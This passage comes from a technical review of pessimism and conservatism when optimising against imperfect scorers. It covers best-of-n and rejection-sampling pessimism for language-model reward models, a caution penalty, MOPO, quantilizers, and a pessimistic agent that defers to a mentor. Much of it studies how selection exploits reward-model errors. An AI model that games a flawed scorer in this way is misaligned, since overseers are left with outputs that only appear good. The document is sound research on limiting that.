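The first term falls because more samples make a good answer more likely to appear. The second rises because best-of-*n* can make an answer up to *n* times as likely as it is under the base model, so *n* replaces *C* in the error limit. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at *n* = 100, where each is 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for the general limit √*C* ε. At *n* = 10,000, the second term reaches 1, the full range of the rewards, so the guarantee no longer rules out any error.

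These are upper limits, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the shortfall grows with √*n*. They show that in the worst case no choice of *n* can reduce the shortfall in proportion to ε. Best-of-*n* has only one setting, *n*, which controls both how many answers the program examines and how far selection can stray from the base model.

### Pessimism by rejection sampling

Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the two separately. It samples *n* answers, scores them, and gives each answer *y* the weight

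$$w(y) = \max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where *r̂* is the score and β sets the strength of the pessimism. The algorithm chooses the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through sampled answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample.

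The table shows the result for a base model with four equally likely answers, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| β | Cut-off λ | Answer scoring 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 17.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

The algorithm takes the highest score when β is small and stays close to the base model when β is large. For rewards between 0 and 1, it can make an answer at most about 1/β + 1 times as likely as it is under the base model, however many samples it draws.

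The rule never estimates the uncertainty of an individual answer, but it still maximises a lower bound. Take any policy with coverage coefficient *C*. Its average score can exceed its true reward by at most √*C* ε, and a product's square root is never more than the average of the two factors. So

$$\text{true reward} \;\ge\; \text{average score} - \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon \;\ge\; \text{average score} - \frac{\beta C}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

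The weights above give the policy that maximizes the right-hand side. The penalty applies to the policy as a whole for moving away from answers where the scorer's average error is known.

With enough samples, the shortfall is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The best β is ε/√*C*, which makes all three terms equal and matches the general limit up to a constant. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is of order 0.03, compared with 0.1 for best-of-*n*. The algorithm needs roughly 300 samples, ignoring logarithms, while best-of-*n* needs 100. More samples never break the guarantee, but quality can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level.

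Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on maths and science questions with four reward models. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, used without selection. The first number in each pair is for their algorithm and the second for best-of-*n* with 8,192 samples.

| Questions | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Armo, 7 billion |
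|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU, maths and chemistry | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic algorithm has the higher average in eight of the twelve cases and trails by less than a point in the others. The difference is clearly larger than the margins of error only with the OASST model on GSM8K. The comparison also favours the pessimistic algorithm, because Huang and colleagues report its results for the best β but fix *n* at 8,192 for best-of-*n*. The results are stronger evidence that the algorithm avoids large losses with a poor scorer than that it is more accurate in general.

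Their theory suggests a reason for the small differences. Best-of-*n* reaches the general limit, up to a logarithmic factor, when the better policy doesn't increase any one answer's probability by a much larger factor than the others'. A policy that gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the base model, multiplies the probability of each by the same 1/*p*, so right-or-wrong questions are a favourable case for best-of-*n*. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference when grading covers the whole proof rather than just the final answer.

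### A penalty for each unfamiliar answer

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. They call it *caution*, the reverse of curiosity. The first part of the reward model, which stays fixed, turns a question and answer into a list of numbers. A smaller network learns to predict those numbers for answers that the language model typically writes, without needing correctness labels. The penalty is the smaller network's squared prediction error, and best-of-*n* then uses the reduced scores. This adds about as much computation as scoring the answers again, which is much less than training several reward models.

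The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, with *n* from 1 to 512. The predictor was trained only on questions from the GSM8K training set, so MATH-500 tests it on harder maths and BIG-Bench Hard tests it on a different domain. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any *n*, followed by the accuracy at *n* = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
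| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline and raises the peak. Yu, Wu and Block put the reward and the penalty on the same scale, then varied the penalty's share of the combined score from 0 to 1. They also tried the usual curiosity method, where the fixed network has random weights.

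| Penalty's share | Accuracy at 512, reward-model features | Accuracy at 512, random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

At the best setting, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward. The random network helps much less, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters mainly in the features the reward model uses for scoring. Full-size predictors had about half the training error of the small ones but ended with lower accuracy, 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. They had also become good at reproducing unfamiliar features, which made those features harder to detect.

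In one GSM8K example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th. In another example, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from detecting the expected format, which a simple check could do with less computation.

### When the penalty works better alone

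The BIG-Bench Hard results do not easily fit the usual account of pessimism. When the reward model's score determined the choice, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%, so the highest-scoring of 512 answers was almost always wrong. Correct answers were available, since selecting by the penalty alone found one for 22.1% of the questions. Adding the reward back to the score halved that accuracy.

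With only one answer to choose from (*n* = 1), every method has the same accuracy, which can't be much above the reward model's peak of 17.3%. The penalty alone therefore does better than a random pick. Answers that resemble typical GSM8K solutions were right more often, even on questions from another domain.

But a penalty used alone rewards typical answers. It isn't a lower confidence bound, because there is no estimate to subtract it from. Its success is evidence that this reward model works poorly on these questions, not that subtracting uncertainty from a useful score helps. Yu, Wu and Block attribute the collapse to misleading surface patterns that dominate the reward model's scores on problems much harder than those it was trained on. When the scores are misleading even for familiar-looking answers, subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity corrects only part of the error.

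Their theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming a linear model of rewards in which the true reward depends only on familiar features and all the scorer's errors come from unfamiliar ones. Under these assumptions, caution beats best-of-*n* by a margin that grows with √(ln *n*). But best-of-*n* also keeps improving as *n* grows in this model, so the theorem doesn't explain the decline seen in the experiments.

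### Is the earlier method too conservative?

Yu, Wu and Block argue that Huang and colleagues' algorithm is overly conservative because it limits how far the whole distribution of answers can move, which holds back good unusual answers along with those that exploit the scorer. The formula for the weights partly supports this criticism. The weight depends only on the score, so an ordinary answer and a bizarre one that both score 0.9 get the same weight, whereas caution can separate them.

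The charge lacks a direct test, because the main experiments compare caution with selection by the reward model, not with the earlier algorithm. Both papers used GSM8K and the OASST reward model, but with different language models and sample sizes, so their accuracies aren't comparable. Yu, Wu and Block point out that the earlier method rarely beat best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n*, while caution raised peak accuracy on GSM8K by 3.3 points.

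The two methods also differ in what they assume about the scorer's errors. Huang and colleagues prove that when only the average error is known, and the errors could fall on any answers, no method can guarantee much more than theirs. Caution also assumes that the errors fall mostly on answers with unfamiliar features. On GSM8K this assumption let it keep good answers that a uniform limit might have held back, but on BIG-Bench Hard it left accuracy at half of what the penalty achieved alone.

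## What pessimism costs in capability

A planner that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from its scores will sometimes reject a better option than the one it keeps. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a pessimistic policy avoids regions its data barely cover, even if their true value is high. Pessimism also gives up exploration, so the agent never learns what unfamiliar actions are worth. This may partly explain why MRS.Q, which takes the minimum of ten value functions, fell slightly behind MR.Q on DeepMind Control. Measuring uncertainty also takes computation, for extra networks or extra samples.

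### A break-even model

Suppose a familiar action is known to be worth 1. An unfamiliar action is worth 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the planner's estimate of it has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The planner takes the unfamiliar action if the estimate minus a penalty *c* is above 1. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*, a good unfamiliar action passes this test with probability Φ(1 − *c*) and a bad one with probability Φ(−1 − *c*). A good one gains 1 point over the familiar action and a bad one loses 1, so the expected gain is

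$$p\,\Phi(1-c) - (1-p)\,\Phi(-1-c)$$

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduces the share of bad unfamiliar actions the planner accepts from 16% to 2%, but it also reduces the share of good ones from 84% to 50%.

| Chance that the unfamiliar action is good | Gain, no penalty | Gain, penalty 1 | Best penalty | Gain at best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.45 | −1.10 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.34 |
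| 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 2.30 | 0.0005 |

The best penalty puts the threshold at the estimate where a good action and a bad one are equally likely. An estimate of *x* is *e*^(2(*x* − 1)) times as likely to come from a good action as from a bad one. The odds are therefore even when *p e*^(2(*x* − 1)) = 1 − *p*, which gives

$$c^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

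If most unfamiliar options are good, the best penalty is negative, that is, a bonus. A penalty of 1 beats no penalty only when fewer than 28% of unfamiliar options are good. The planner can't infer this share from the spread of its estimates, because the share depends on the environment and on where the options come from. For noise with standard deviation σ, the formula for the best penalty is multiplied by σ², so at *p* = 0.5 the best penalty is zero however noisy the estimate is.

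The caution penalty worked best on GSM8K at four times the weight of the reward, which suggests that few of the unfamiliar answers there were good.

The stakes matter as well. If a good option gains *G* and a bad one loses *L*, while the estimates stay as they were, the best penalty is

$$c^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,L}{p\,G}$$

Suppose the agent will face the same choice 100 times and a single try reveals whether the action is good. A good action gains 100 points in total, while a bad one loses only 1 point because the agent doesn't repeat it. At *p* = 0.1, the best penalty of 1.10 becomes a bonus of 1.20. If instead a bad action loses 100 times what a good one gains, the best penalty at *p* = 0.5 rises from 0 to 2.30.

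### Penalty weights in offline learning

Most measurements of penalty size come from offline reinforcement learning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained several models on recorded play, generated short rollouts with them, and trained a policy on those rollouts with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* is the largest standard deviation any of the models predicts for the outcome, and λ is a weight the user chooses.

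Their guarantee shows what the penalty can cost. Let η(π) be the true return of a policy π, and ε(π) the total uncertainty it meets inside the model. If *u* really does bound the model's error, and λ correctly converts that error into lost reward, the learned policy returns at least

$$\max_\pi\,\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon(\pi)\}$$

The factor of two arises because the model may underestimate a good policy's return by λε, and the penalty then subtracts λε again. Suppose λ is 1, an expert policy returns 100 with a total uncertainty of 30, and a plain policy returns 60 with an uncertainty of 5. The expert policy guarantees the agent at least 40 and the plain policy at least 50, so the agent may earn only half of what the expert would. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a bound with the same factor of two. Its method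 is stricter outside the region where it treats the model as reliable, since it ends the rollout there and its analysis assumes the largest possible loss.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets from the D4RL benchmark, covering four kinds of recorded data for each of three simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is an expert. MOPO outscored MBPO, the unpenalised algorithm it builds on, on 11 of the datasets, and averaged 36.7 against MBPO's 23.5. The exception was the dataset of mixed expert and mediocre play for Hopper, a one-legged robot. MOPO scored 23.7 there and MBPO 56.0, although MBPO's runs varied widely. A network trained to imitate the same data scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes MOPO's failure to recover expert-level performance present in its data as common.

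Too much pessimism looks like the obvious explanation, but later experiments point the other way. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, searched jointly over the type of penalty, its weight, the length of the rollouts and the number of models. MOPO had tried only 1 and 5 for both the weight and the rollout length. These are the results for Hopper:

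| Recorded data | Imitation | MBPO | MOPO | Tuned version | Tuned weight | Tuned rollout length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 47 |
| Half-trained agent | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 37.3 | 42 |
| An agent's training history | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 90.8 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Expert and mediocre play | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 105.8 | 39.1 | 43 |

In the last row, the search kept MOPO's type of penalty but made it much heavier. Longer rollouts train the policy on more of the situations it creates, but they also give it more chances to exploit the model's errors, which is presumably why the heavy penalty helped. A small penalty can therefore also reduce capability if it forces the designer to keep rollouts short.

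Across all 12 datasets, the tuned version averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO in the same code. Lu and colleagues changed four settings at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty weight alone. The best weights also don't follow a simple rule. They ranged from 0.99 to 37.3 on the six datasets where the search chose the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty. Among the three of these datasets for the two-legged Walker2d, the one with expert play got the lightest penalty. The break-even model suggests it should be heavier, because unfamiliar actions are less likely to be improvements when the data already contain expert play.

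A real offline learner also has no obvious way to find these weights, since it can't compare policies by running them in the environment. Lu and colleagues tested a more realistic version that used one setup for every dataset and adjusted the weight automatically during training. It averaged 49.0, keeping a good share of the improvement without tuning for each task.

Pessimism reduces capability partly because its penalties don't closely match the model's errors. On data recorded from other policies, the ensemble's standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the model's true error for HalfCheetah, a running robot. The correlation fell to 0.61 in rollouts from policies that had learned to exploit the model. Some accurate predictions therefore get a large penalty, and some bad ones a small one.

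The penalties tracked the model's error better than they tracked distance from the data, so the agent can still do something new. Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah running and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017 and MBPO 2,971, while the best of three methods that keep the policy close to recorded behaviour scored 1,070. Penalising likely model error can thus limit performance much less than keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour.

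MOPO's measure has another drawback that these tests can't reveal. A model's predicted standard deviation for an outcome includes the world's own randomness. Even with a perfect model of a game of chance, *u* would be large for every action with a random outcome, so the agent would become risk-averse though no one chose that. Lu and colleagues note that work of this kind had so far used only deterministic environments. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also points out that an ensemble's variance mixes randomness with uncertainty about the model, and it proposes learning without an explicit penalty.

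Other recent work keeps the penalty but makes its strength adjustable. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty with a weight that can be tuned on real robots, and aims to allow cautious moves beyond the data rather than prevent them entirely. In *ROLeR* (2024), a paper on recommender systems, the variant that penalised uncertainty most sharply earned the lowest total reward on all four datasets.

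### Quantilizers

A designer who can't measure uncertainty can instead limit how strongly the program selects for high-scoring actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a rule in a 2016 workshop paper, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A *quantilizer* ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take.

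Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* makes an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. For any harm that can't be negative, however it is spread over the actions,

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[\text{harm}]$$

If a human's actions cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most one time in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous. A commenter on the web post *explained simply quantilizers* singles out Taylor's optimality theorem as the important part of the work. According to the theorem, no other rule does better if all one knows about the harm is that its average is low under the base distribution.

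The same commenter suggests that best-of-*n* is simpler and almost as good. With normally distributed scores, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of actions averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. Both rules make any action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the quantilizer scores higher for the same cap on harm. It makes every action in the top 1% 100 times as likely, whereas the best of 100 falls below the top 1% in 37% of cases. However, the quantilizer also has a larger KL divergence from the base distribution, 4.6 against 3.6. A quantilizer with a divergence of 3.6 would average only 2.31, so best-of-*n* scores higher for the same divergence.

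A program can approximate a quantilizer by sampling 1,000 answers and returning one of the top ten at random. This keeps the factor of 100 but takes ten times as many samples as best-of-100. In a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who favours risk-averse AI says that training a network to behave like a quantilizer is an open problem.

The cap that limits harm limits rare successes just as strictly. Suppose the base distribution gives a brilliant plan a probability of one in a million. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses that plan at most once in 10,000 tries, even if it scores the plan perfectly. Lowering *q* to 0.0001 raises the chance to one in 100, but also raises the bound on harm by a factor of 100. Giving up rare successes to limit harm is a good trade when ordinary competent actions are enough, but a poor one when the task needs something no human would normally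 try.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when the ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the bound because the factors from each choice multiply. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that chooses afresh at each of three steps can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. Choosing once from ranked whole plans would keep the factor at 100, but the program would have to evaluate those plans in advance.

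### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the loss of exploration by letting a pessimistic agent ask for help. Their idealised agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, scores each plan by its lowest expected return under any of those models, and picks the plan with the highest score.

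Suppose the agent assigns three models probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 under all of them, while a new plan is worth 0.9 under the two likelier models and 0 under the third. At β = 0.95, the agent considers only the two likelier models and takes the new plan. At β = 0.99, it considers all three and keeps the familiar plan, although the new one is worth 0.88 on average.

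The agent can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. To decide when to defer, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and computes what the mentor would score. It defers if the mentor's score exceeds its own best worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if all its plans score 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of deferring falls to zero.

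Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event *E* that is simple enough to compute, and imagine a model that agrees with the true world until *E* occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model before *E* happens. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, every plan that causes *E* scores 0, so the agent picks something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time by its own choice is at most

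$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where *w* is the agent's initial belief in the true world and *c_E* is the initial weight of the disaster model relative to it. With *w* = 0.01 and *c_E* = 0.1, setting β to 0.99 gives a bound of 10, which rules out nothing. A bound of 1% requires β = 0.99999. (Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period of watching the mentor could make *w* much larger.)

The theorem doesn't require a definition of a bad event. This is also a drawback, because the theorem applies to the first cure for a disease as much as to the first catastrophe. An agent cautious enough to avoid every simple unprecedented event will leave the good ones to its mentor.

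Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that their agent is intractable unless its class of models is very simple, and that their performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The results also require the true world to be among the agent's models. They cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

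A program that just imitated the mentor could also be expected to reach the mentor's level, so the pessimistic agent has to do better to justify its use. Cohen and Hutter prove that it does in a toy problem where heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor flips a fair coin. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time at any β. For complex tasks, they argue informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could use those patterns. Nobody can run the full agent to check this argument.

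### When one success is enough

In some searches, the only aim is one verified success, and a failed attempt wastes only computation. The break-even formula then gives a bonus. If an attempt uses 1 unit of computation and a success is worth 10,000 units, an option with a one-in-1,000 chance of being good should get a bonus of 1.15.

Single-player versions of Monte Carlo tree search aggregate returns optimistically in deterministic puzzles, where the program can replay the best solution it has found. A branch with a low average return can still contain the best solution, so some of these programs favour branches whose returns vary widely.

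Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply the idea to open research problems. Their system, TTT-Discover, has a language model write 512 candidate solutions in each of 50 rounds and trains the model on the results after every round. Each new attempt starts from an earlier solution *s*, which the system picks by the highest

$$Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

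*Q*(*s*) is the highest reward among the solutions written directly from *s*, or the reward of *s* itself if the system hasn't yet built on it. *P*(*s*) is larger for solutions that rank higher. *n*(*s*) is the number of times the system has built on *s* or its descendants, and *T* is the total count for all solutions. The bracket is the range of rewards so far. AlphaZero's formula has nearly the same form but uses the mean instead of the maximum.

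Training also favours the best attempts. It weights each one by *e* raised to a multiple of its reward, so a few excellent solutions can outweigh many decent ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust the multiple during training because a large one makes early training unstable and a small one no longer distinguishes between solutions later on.

With an open model and about $500 of computation per problem, TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote a program for a matrix operation used in protein folding that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. In a test on the same chip, the full method reached 1,203 microseconds, compared with 1,986 when training for the average reward and 5,352 for the best of 25,600 independent attempts. This supports training for the best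 attempt, but no test replaced the maximum in *Q*(*s*) with the mean, so the effect of that choice is unknown.

Taking the maximum is safe in the Erdős problem because anyone can recompute the bound from the construction. Running times are noisier. If 25,600 equally fast programs were each timed once with 1% noise, the apparent winner would look about 4% faster than it was. On another task, timings varied so much between machines of one type that a different program came first on each of three machines, and none beat the best human entry by a significant margin. Repeated timings can correct this, but they can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing, which may be a problem in the system's biology task. There, the system beat existing methods on a benchmark for cleaning up gene-activity data, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the benchmark doesn't guarantee biological validity.

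In proof search, the formal checker is an exact scorer, but it only accepts or rejects. Every branch's highest reward so far is 0 until the search finds a proof, so a rule like the one above can't rank the branches. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method doesn't yet work with such rewards. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, got around this by generating easier problems related to the target problem and training on those first.

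A proof search can also use a learned estimate of how promising each partial proof is, which reintroduces estimation error. The search may abandon the only route to the proof if its estimate for that route is too pessimistic. Optimistic estimates waste computation on dead ends and may use up the whole budget, but the checker will still reject a false proof.
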